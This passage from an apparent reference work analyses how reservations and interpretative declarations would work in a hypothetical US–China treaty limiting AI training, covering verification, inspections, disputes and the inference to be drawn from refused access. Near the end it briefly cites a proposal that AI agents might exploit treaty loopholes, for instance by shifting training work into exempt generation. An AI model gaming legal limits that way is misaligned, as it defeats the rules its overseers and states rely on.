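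Article 298 of the Convention also lets a party exclude disputes about military activities from binding settlement, at ratification or later. In 2006, ten years after ratifying, China excluded these disputes and every other category the article allows. A proposed American declaration would go further by making American consent conditional on the understanding that each party has the exclusive right to decide whether its own activities are "military", according to the text that UNCLOS Debate reproduces. The United States has not joined the Convention. If it joined on this condition, other parties could argue that Article 309 prohibits the declaration, because conditional declarations follow the rules for reservations.

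A party to an AI agreement might well want the same exclusive right to decide what counts as a sensitive data centre. Disagreement about inspections would be harder to tolerate than disagreement about naval exercises, because a warship can enter the zone over the coastal state's protest, but an inspector cannot enter a locked computer hall. The party refusing access would therefore prevail until someone settled the dispute.

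### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty, already has a clause on declarations. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

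Article 34 of the Framework Convention prohibits all reservations except one kind (Council of Europe, 2024). A federal state may limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its regions, as long as the Convention applies fully to the central government.

Its rule on private companies is more unusual. Parties must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the Convention's main principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies, it must declare which it has chosen, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

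Three parties or signatories had filed one by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

| Declaring party or signatory | Date | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024 | Apply the main principles and obligations |
| Ukraine | May 2025 | Take other appropriate measures |
| European Union | May 2026 | Apply the main principles and obligations through the EU's AI Act |

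Each of these declarations announces a choice that the treaty offers, so they are not interpretative declarations. They do show how much required declarations can vary in usefulness. The EU named the law it would use, so other parties can read it and check. Ukraine largely repeated the treaty's wording and identified no measure. If an AI agreement required each party to declare how it would protect secrets during inspections, the agreement would also have to specify what the declaration must contain.

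The Framework Convention had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. It enters into force after five signatories have ratified, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

Even once in force, the Council of Europe Convention would not limit training runs or subject them to inspection. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. Parties report on their own measures and set up their own oversight bodies. The Convention therefore offers a model for organising declarations, but no experience of using them when a rival wants to carry out inspections.

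### Evidence on membership and compliance

Supporters of flexible treaties argue that more states will join if they can adjust or explain their obligations. Critics argue that the obligations then mean less. Several researchers have collected relevant data, mostly from human rights treaties.

Gamble (1980), in *Reservations to Multilateral Treaties*, examined 1,164 treaties from 1919 to 1971 and found that about 85 per cent had attracted no reservations. Many of these treaties were technical or had few parties, so the figure is a poor guide to whether rival states would attach reservations to an intrusive agreement.

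*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer, 2007) studied reservations, understandings and declarations to the main United Nations human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies filed more of them than other states did. One explanation is that these governments expect courts and voters to hold them to what they sign, so they define it more carefully. On this explanation, a long declaration can be a sign that a state intends to comply, because a state that plans to ignore a treaty has little reason to explain how it interprets the terms.

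*Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) examined individual paragraphs of ten core human rights treaties and found that states were more likely to make reservations to demanding provisions, meaning those that create strong, precise obligations and require action at home. The type of government did not explain the pattern on its own. Inspection duties are precise and intrusive, so most statements made about an AI agreement are likely to concern them.

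In *Protecting Human Rights*, Landman (2005) compared 193 countries from 1976 to 2000. He scored a state's ratification of a treaty lower if its reservations weakened the obligations, and found a modest positive relationship between ratification and respect for rights. Because this measure combines the effect of joining with the effect of reserving, it does not show whether a state would have behaved better without its reservation.

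It is difficult to measure how allowing declarations affects whether states join a treaty and comply with it. A researcher can observe that a state joined with a declaration, but not what it would have done if the treaty had prohibited declarations. States that file declarations also differ from other states in ways that affect compliance. Researchers often count interpretative declarations together with reservations or leave them out, which makes their effect harder to isolate.

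Simple comparisons of membership favour neither permitting nor prohibiting reservations. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer prohibits them and has 198 parties. The Convention on the Rights of the Child permits them, has attracted a great many, and has 196 parties. The purpose of the treaty and the disadvantages of staying out probably matter more than the clause on reservations. None of these studies measured whether a declaration about inspections made inspections less effective, which negotiators of an AI agreement would most need to know.

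### Alternatives to declarations

A declaration records a disagreement and leaves the parties to resolve it later. Negotiators have several ways to resolve it instead:

| Method | What it settles | Typical speed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | What a phrase means, for every state that accepts the statement | Days to months during negotiations | Any state whose agreement is needed |
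| Technical annex | Definitions, numbers and procedures | About a year for an uncontested change | Depends on the treaty's voting rule |
| Facility arrangement | What inspectors may do at one site | Months for each site | The host or the inspectorate |
| Option clause | Which of several permitted duties a party accepts | Immediately, when the party files its choice | Nobody, once the treaty contains the options |
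| Technical body with power to interpret | What a provision means for all parties | Days to months | Anyone with a veto |
| Binding adjudication | A particular dispute between particular parties | Years | A state that has not accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction |
| Amendment | Any question, including whether to change a duty | Years | Often any party |

An agreed statement, like those the two delegations initialled in 1972, is usually the best choice for a question that has a definite answer, such as whether computation used to generate training data counts towards a limit. Negotiators need only a sentence or two and perhaps a worked calculation. They will leave such a question open only if they have overlooked it or cannot agree on the answer, and if they cannot agree, an agreed statement is impossible.

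Annexes suit details that will change. In the draft AI agreement, Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an "AI chip" to an annex, since manufacturers will keep producing new kinds. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference. The parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the Convention's list after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. Twenty months is quick for a treaty, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

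Facility arrangements deal with secrets that differ from one building to another. At some chemical plants, the host and the OPCW, which inspects them, must conclude an agreement within 90 days of the first inspection unless both decide it is unnecessary. The agreement can specify which areas inspectors will visit and which records they will see. A general declaration about "access" has to use the same words for a cloud company and a weapons laboratory, whereas separate arrangements can give inspectors more freedom at the cloud company. However, an inspectorate might have to negotiate thousands of arrangements, and a host could delay the ones it disliked. Negotiators could reduce both problems by writing a standard arrangement that applies until the two sides agree on another.

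With an option clause, negotiators agree on the acceptable choices in advance and each party selects one. A treaty might let a host choose between resident inspectors and sealed instruments, as long as both provided enough evidence. The default strongly affects which option states end up with. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, compared treaties that let states opt in to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice with treaties that let them opt out. States were far more likely to end up accepting the Court's jurisdiction under the opt-out treaties, although the legal choice was the same. An AI agreement should therefore make the stronger form of inspection the default and require any party that wants the weaker form to file a notice.

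Some treaties let an institution decide what they mean. At the International Monetary Fund, the Executive Board can decide a question of interpretation quickly, and a member then has three months to appeal to the Board of Governors. In July 2001, trade ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States used a similar power to issue a binding interpretation of the protection their free trade agreement gave foreign investors. Companies had already brought claims under the provision, and some complained that the ministers were amending the agreement rather than interpreting it. An inspectorate with this power would face the same complaint if it read "access to a suspected site" as including every record on the computers there.

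The draft AI agreement lets its technical body change rules but does not expressly let it interpret them. Its Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each Council member has a veto. Another paragraph of Article III gives members a veto over all the technical body's decisions, so it is unclear whether a member can also veto the change during the thirty days.

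Changing a threshold can sometimes make a dispute about wording irrelevant. In the earlier counting example, the training run came to 8 × 10^21 FLOP when generation was excluded, just below the reporting threshold. If the Director-General lowered the threshold to 7 × 10^21, the party would have to report the run whether or not generation was counted. But other developers would also have to report smaller runs, and the government that wanted generation excluded could veto the change in the Council. The emergency power does not cover the access duties, so it could not be used to settle whether inspectors may read activity logs.

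Adjudication gives the parties a reasoned outside ruling, but it is slow. The Philippines began a case against China under the Law of the Sea Convention in January 2013, and the tribunal gave its main award in July 2016. China refused to take part and called the award void. It had excluded military disputes in 2006, but the exclusion was only partly effective. The tribunal declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and a Philippine military detachment, but it did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, partly because China had described that work as civilian. In an AI case, a government might avoid a ruling by calling a data centre military, but doing so could arouse suspicion. A ruling that took three years would also come too late for inspectors who needed logs that an operator could delete the same day.

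Amendment is the only one of these methods that can openly replace a duty with another, and it is usually the hardest. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, would take effect only after every party had accepted it. States sometimes negotiate a separate agreement instead. Many industrial countries disliked the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on deep-sea mining, and Belgium complained about them when it signed in 1984. A declaration could not change those rules, but a separate agreement changed them in July 1994, a few months before the Convention entered into force. When Germany joined that October, it called the link between the Convention and the 1994 agreement fundamental.

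Negotiators will probably combine several methods. They can put counting rules in an agreed statement or an annex, and site-specific protections in facility arrangements. They could then allow declarations only on the remaining phrases, so that each declaration identifies a disagreement they have failed to settle.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is this reference's own illustration of how an AI agreement could regulate declarations. No government has proposed it.

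> **Reservations and interpretative declarations**
>
> 1. No State may make a reservation to an article on reporting, registration, monitoring or inspection, or to an annex that implements such an article.
> 2. A State that intends to declare how it reads such an article or annex shall send a draft to the depositary at least 120 days before depositing its instrument of ratification. The draft shall identify the words concerned and describe what inspectors could see and do under that reading. The depositary shall circulate the draft without delay.
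> 3. Within 90 days of receiving the draft, each Party and signatory shall reply that it accepts the reading, rejects it or takes no position. A State that does not reply takes no position.
> 4. The State may file the declaration when it ratifies. If it changes the substance of the draft, it shall first circulate the new version for replies under paragraph 3.
> 5. A declaration does not change any Party's obligations and is not in itself a ground for refusing or delaying an inspection.
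> 6. A declaration expires three years after the Agreement enters into force for the State, unless the State renews it under paragraphs 2 and 3. A Party may use the same procedure to make a new declaration after ratification.

Paragraph 1 covers annexes because they often contain the inspection procedures, and a ban on reservations to the articles alone would allow reservations like the American one on chemical samples. Some governments will be tempted to evade the ban by presenting a reservation as a declaration, as parties to the Law of the Sea Convention have accused one another of doing. The description required by paragraph 2 makes this harder. A state would have to write, for example, that inspectors could count the chips but not read the logs, and other states could judge the consequences without guessing at its intentions.

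States file draft declarations before ratification because other states have the most influence then. Once a state has joined, an objection may do little more than record disagreement. A state that learns in advance that its main rival rejects its reading can revise that reading, negotiate an agreed statement or decide not to join. The 120 days leave it about a month after the replies to choose.

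The reply period corrects a weakness in the ordinary rules, which set no deadline for answering a declaration. Treating silence as acceptance would be simpler, but Canada and Denmark have shown that governments will file blanket statements to prevent this. A government can answer "no position" to stay out of a dispute that does not concern it. But in an agreement led by the United States and China, either should expect questions if it gives that answer to the other's declaration.

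Paragraph 5 stops a host from treating its declaration as permission to refuse access. The host can still argue that its reading of the treaty is correct, and if it is, the treaty itself gives the host the right to withhold the logs.

Declarations expire because the reasons for them may disappear, for example when verification tools improve. Renewal forces the state to reconsider and lets the other parties change their replies. The three-year limit is a compromise, since a shorter one would keep foreign ministries permanently occupied with renewals and a longer one could outlast several generations of chips. Expiry has a limited effect, however, because a government can keep reading the treaty the same way after its declaration lapses.

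The procedure would be awkward for the United States if the Senate added an understanding at the last moment, because the President would have to circulate it and wait four months, and could not drop it if another party rejected it. The administration would do better to circulate likely understandings while the Foreign Relations Committee was still holding hearings, so that senators could read the replies before voting. If the Nixon administration had done this with its definition of a heavy missile in 1972, senators would have had the Soviet rejection in writing before they approved the agreement.

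## Testing declarations on the draft AI agreement

The draft agreement has no clause on declarations, so the ordinary law of treaties would govern anything a party filed when it ratified. The four hypothetical statements in the table all begin with "we understand", but only some are interpretative declarations.

| Label | Text | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We understand 'supervised access to all data' in Article IV to mean that inspectors may read the data at the training facility but may not copy it." | Clarifies the text |
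| Counting | "We understand 'training run' in Article II to exclude computation spent on generating outputs for training." | Doubtful |
| Military sites | "We understand the duty in Article X to grant access within 24 hours to exclude any site that we designate as military." | Reservation |
| Attestation | "We understand that hardware attestation at our facilities replaces resident inspectors under Articles IV and VII." | Reservation |

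### Classifying and answering the four statements

The data declaration stays close to the text of Article IV, which already protects the data against copying and removal. The declaration goes slightly further by confining inspectors to the site, whereas Article IV also allows review through approved "secure mechanisms" and does not specify who chooses between the two.

The word "read" is the most likely to cause trouble. By a common rule of thumb, a training run at the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP would use about 180 billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 135 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about a thousand years. A rival could therefore accept the declaration while stating that "read" includes running searches on the host's machines and keeping the results. It might also ask for a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone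 alters the file. Inspectors could later use the hashes to check that the developer had trained on the data they saw. Nobody can rebuild a large file from its hash, so a host would struggle to argue that a hash is a copy. If the host refused all this, the Technical Body could turn down the run, because Article IV allows it to deny approval for insufficient access to data.

The counting declaration interprets a defined term, as an interpretative declaration should, but its reading is poor. The better reading counts generation and parameter updates together when they alternate in a single run. Under the Guide to Practice, a declaration with a poor reading is still interpretative, and a tribunal could reject that reading. The statement would become a reservation if the state added that it would not report such runs, whatever anyone else decided.

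This declaration matters most for models that already exist. The draft prohibits post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these have openly released weights. Developers do much of their reinforcement learning during post-training, and generating attempts can use more computation than updating the model. A party that left generation out of its FLOP count could retrain powerful existing models far more than its rivals thought the agreement allowed.

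A rival should oppose the counting declaration in writing, give its own reading and show the total it produces, and press for an agreed statement before either side ratifies. It should add that it objects to the declaration if a tribunal later finds it to be a reservation.

The military-sites statement is a reservation despite its wording. Article X requires access to "a suspected site" and contains no exception for the statement to interpret. The state would also decide for itself which sites were military, and could do so even after receiving a request. The reservation would probably be invalid because it conflicts with the agreement's object and purpose. According to the International Law Commission, a treaty's preamble helps to establish its object and purpose, and the draft's preamble recognises that the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

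Another rule in the Guide would give the other parties more control over this reservation. If a treaty is the founding instrument of an international organisation, a reservation needs the acceptance of the organisation's competent organ, such as the one that can amend the treaty. The draft sets up a coalition with a council, a technical body and a budget, so it probably qualifies. The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any later party's reservations. The Council's silence would not count as acceptance. Before the agreement entered into force, a reservation would be accepted only if no signatory objected within twelve months.

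The United States and China have the least need for a military exemption, because each can already block a challenge inspection in the Council. A third country with large military data centres would gain more from one. Article X gives every host some protection, since the host must approve the inspectors and need not accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. A rival could object to the reservation and offer lighter terms at a few named sites, like those Article VII already allows for routine checks on sensitive clusters.

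With hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has run, and inspectors can check the report remotely. Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors to be "physically present" at the facility to approve a monitored training run. A state that offers attestation instead is proposing to meet its duty in a different way that it considers equivalent. Under the Guide, such a proposal is a reservation.

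Article VII is more flexible. It lists both in-person inspectors and on-chip mechanisms among the methods the Technical Body may use. But the attestation statement would transfer the choice of method from the Technical Body to the host. A statement that Article VII "permits the Technical Body to accept attestation in place of resident inspectors" would have correctly clarified the text.

Whether a rival should accept attestation depends on how well it works. Dong argues that properly designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that others besides developers can hold these records too. Baker and colleagues doubt that current on-chip checks are secure, and say owners might have to replace insecure chips. By contrast, they think interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation.

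Relying on a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues expect that developing mechanisms that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state will take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. The LessWrong post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as "still tiny" and short of talent and funding. A rival would do well to reject the attestation statement for now, but offer to reconsider it after engineers from both countries have spent a year trying to break the system.

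### One refused inspection under Article XI

Suppose the United States files the counting declaration, China rejects it, and both ratify anyway. An American developer then carries out the run from the earlier counting example, which totals 8 × 10^21 FLOP without generation and 1.1 × 10^22 with it. Chinese inspectors at the cluster notice the activity and ask to see the training code and data. The operator refuses because Article IV lets parties train below the Monitored Threshold without oversight, and the run is below that threshold by the American count.

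China can raise the refusal under Article XI, the draft's procedure for disputes:

| Step | Deadline | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States acknowledges China's notice | 36 hours | Nobody |
| The United States provides clarification | 5 days | Nobody |
| The Executive Council orders documents or technical sessions | None | The United States or China |
| The Executive Council approves a challenge inspection | None | The United States or China |
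| The Executive Council finds a violation and chooses a response | None | The United States or China |

Article XI does not specify whether the five days begin with China's notice or with the American acknowledgement. If they begin with the acknowledgement, China could wait six and a half days.

In either case, the clarification is unlikely to help. The United States will cite its declaration, which China has already read and rejected.

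Scher and colleagues chose five days because the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows seemed too slow for AI. But this run would take about three hours on a thousand H100s at the speed assumed earlier, so it would end long before the United States had to acknowledge the notice. A run at the Strict Threshold would take about twelve days on the same chips.

China's next step is to ask the Executive Council for help. The Council decides by consensus, and a government does not have to abstain when its own conduct is at issue, so the United States can block a finding that it broke the agreement. China can likewise block one that clears the United States. The draft provides no appeal to a court or arbitrator, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for this article, encourages parties to refer disputes to the International Court of Justice.

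The draft handles disputes about restricted research better, because Article VIII lets a division of the Technical Body "interpret and clarify" which research falls under the restrictions. Negotiators could give the Technical Body a similar power over the definition of a training run, though it would be of little use in this dispute if the Council could veto the resulting interpretations.

China can still pressure the United States without the Council's agreement. Chinese inspectors could withhold the written approval that every reported run above the Monitored Threshold needs, delaying other American training runs until the United States changed its position. American inspectors could do the same to Chinese developers.

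A smaller country would be more exposed. If it had filed the counting declaration and the United States and China both rejected it, they could find the country in violation, demand more monitoring, require it to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If the two disagreed, the country would escape these measures, even if its interpretation was weak.

### How an unsettled reading could lead to force

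The deadlock is dangerous because Article XII lets a party act without the Council. If there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing or about to develop superintelligence in violation of any of six listed articles, another party may take "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

A run of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP is far from superintelligence by Scher and colleagues' account, since models trained at about that scale have so far seemed harmless. But under Article II, the parties must assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it lacks the Technical Body's authorisation and breaks the "limits" in Article IV. China could argue that the assumption applies because the developer crossed the Monitored Threshold without approval. A disagreement about how to count computation would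 then establish the hostile purpose that Article XII requires. The United States could reply that the "limits" are the thresholds above which the draft prohibits training, and that failing to report a small run is a lesser breach.

A declaration's effect also depends on which article it interprets. Article XII's list of violations includes breaches of the Article VII duty to accept continuous verification of chip use, but not breaches of Article X, which covers challenge inspections. Refusing a challenge inspection is therefore not a listed violation, though another government might still treat the refusal as evidence of one.

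The draft restrains the use of force. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and governments should treat it as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Scher and colleagues hope that Article XI's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but governments have little reason to wait if the Council cannot reach a decision.

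The government that wants to act also judges whether its own evidence is credible. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it may need that government's consent to find the action unjustified. Under the draft, the parties also agree not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after an attack on a data centre it believed was operating lawfully.

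Article XII cites the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence when no armed attack is under way or imminent, so a strike that met every condition in Article XII could still be unlawful. Parties therefore have another reason to settle what counts as a violation before anyone has to decide whether to act on one.

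### How much a refusal proves

When another state refuses to cooperate, a government has to decide how suspicious to be. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that non-cooperation indicates a violation, as inspectors have sometimes done with nuclear programmes. That presumption makes sense only if honest states seldom refuse.

Suppose 5 per cent of states in some situation are cheating, and that 90 per cent of the cheats refuse a request for access. If only 5 per cent of compliant states refuse, the chance that a refusing state is cheating is:

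(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49 per cent

Now suppose compliant states have declared a reading under which they need not grant this access, and 60 per cent of them refuse. The table applies both refusal rates to 10,000 cases, of which 500 involve cheating. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | 5% of compliant states refuse | 60% of compliant states refuse |
|---|---|---|
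| Cheating states that refuse | 450 | 450 |
| Compliant states that refuse | 475 | 5,700 |
| Chance that a refusing state is cheating | 49% | 7% |
| Chance that a state granting access is cheating | 0.6% | 1.3% |

With the declared reading, a refusal raises the estimated chance that a state is cheating only from 5 to about 7 per cent. Suppose instead that no state had declared this reading, but 60 per cent of compliant states still refused because they sincerely believed the treaty allowed it. A rival that expected only 5 per cent of compliant states to refuse would put the chance that a refusing state was cheating at 49 per cent, when it was really about 7. If the rival accused every state that refused, about 93 of every 100 accusations would be false. A declaration would correct the rival's estimate without making inspections any less informative, since the same states would refuse in either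 case.

The declaration does more harm if it causes the refusals. Some states that would have opened their records may now keep them closed because the declaration gives them a respectable legal reason to. Inspectors then lose that evidence. Access also becomes slightly less reassuring, as the last row of the table shows.

A weaker warning also makes other evidence less conclusive. Suppose a whistleblower reports a secret training run, and such reports are ten times as likely when a state is cheating as when it is not. The report would raise the chance of cheating to about 90 per cent when combined with an ordinary refusal, but to only 44 per cent when combined with a refusal under the declared reading.

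A state that plans to cheat can also file a declaration. If such a state is twice as likely as a compliant one to file this declaration, the filing raises the estimated chance of cheating from 5 to about 10 per cent, and a later refusal raises it to about 14. Other governments should therefore consider who filed a declaration and why, as well as its content.

Negotiators can recover much of the lost information by requiring a host that refuses one kind of access to offer another. In the counting dispute, the operator might refuse to show its code but let inspectors run an agreed program that measured the computation used for generation and for updates. Suppose that, among states that refused the original request, 95 per cent of compliant states but only 20 per cent of cheats would accept this substitute. The chance that a state was cheating would be 56 per cent if it rejected both and less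 than 2 per cent if it accepted the substitute. A declaration that refuses access is therefore much safer if it also offers a substitute.

The draft does not set a standard of proof, so a government cannot tell from these percentages when evidence is "credible". Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction as unacceptable. A government that shared their view might act on much weaker evidence of cheating than a court would require, particularly if it thought that a successful cheat could not be stopped later. A declaration can reduce mistaken suspicion, but a frightened government will still decide for itself how much suspicion to tolerate.

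### Objections to using declarations

One objection is that a declaration by one party encourages the other to impose a matching restriction. If the United States declares that Chinese inspectors may not copy its training data, China will probably declare the same about its own data. Either party is free to adopt the other's reading of the agreement.

The data declaration would do little damage if both countries made it, because developers would keep their trade secrets and inspectors could still search the data on site. But if both made the military-sites statement, each government would keep inspectors out of the places where its rival most feared a secret project. Before filing a declaration, a government should ask whether it would accept the same reading from its main rival. This test discourages overreach, though less so when the two sides are unequal. A country whose armed forces own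 many of its advanced chips would gain more from a mutual military exemption than one whose chips belong mostly to private companies.

Critics can also argue that a declaration hides a failed bargain. If two governments disagree about what inspectors may see, they may have agreed on little more than the words of the inspection article. The SS-19 dispute shows the danger of telling a domestic audience that a definition restrains the other side when that side has rejected it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If a declaration removes that confidence, a government loses its reason to join the agreement.

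Forbidding declarations would not make governments agree, because they can hold different readings without writing them down. They already give different accounts of their AI diplomacy. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement when the article appeared. In a treaty, a declaration would at least make such a difference public, and a clause like the one proposed earlier would require an answer before ratification.

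The objection is right about some declarations and wrong about others. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is the rational choice. By that standard, a rival can accept the data declaration, because inspectors could still find evidence of a prohibited run. The rival should not ratify while the military-sites statement stands, because a government could put a prohibited run in any building it chose to call military. The counting declaration falls between these two. A few unreported runs near the Monitored Threshold may be tolerable, but the same reading would also let a party exceed the prohibited thresholds as its rival counts them.

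A further objection is that declarations become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need about three times less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. If that continued for three years, a training run of 8 × 10^21 FLOP could match one of about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP using today's methods. The draft restricts research partly to slow this trend, but Scher and colleagues still worry about new methods that make better use of inference. The counting declaration would exempt inference when developers used it to generate training outputs.

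Developers would also have a reason to change their methods to fit the exemption. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article that proposes AI agents designed to refuse actions that would breach a treaty, lists legal loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. It also considers whether AI agents might exploit loopholes without a state's instructions. A company could ask an agent to make its training as effective as possible within the declared limit, and the agent might shift much of the work into generation.

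This objection is stronger against reservations than against interpretative declarations. A state can usually revise a declaration as methods change, but under the Guide any other contracting party can stop it from widening a reservation. The Technical Body can also update definitions, subject to the Council's veto. If it defined "training run" to include generation, the counting declaration would be an interpretation of words that no longer applied. The draft's three-yearly review conferences would be a natural time to check whether each declaration still made sense.

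The attestation statement could become more acceptable over time. If the two-to-five-year estimate is right, a system that China or the United States would have good reason to reject in 2026 might be reliable by 2031. The state that filed the statement might then be asking its rival to remove inspectors whom neither side still needed.
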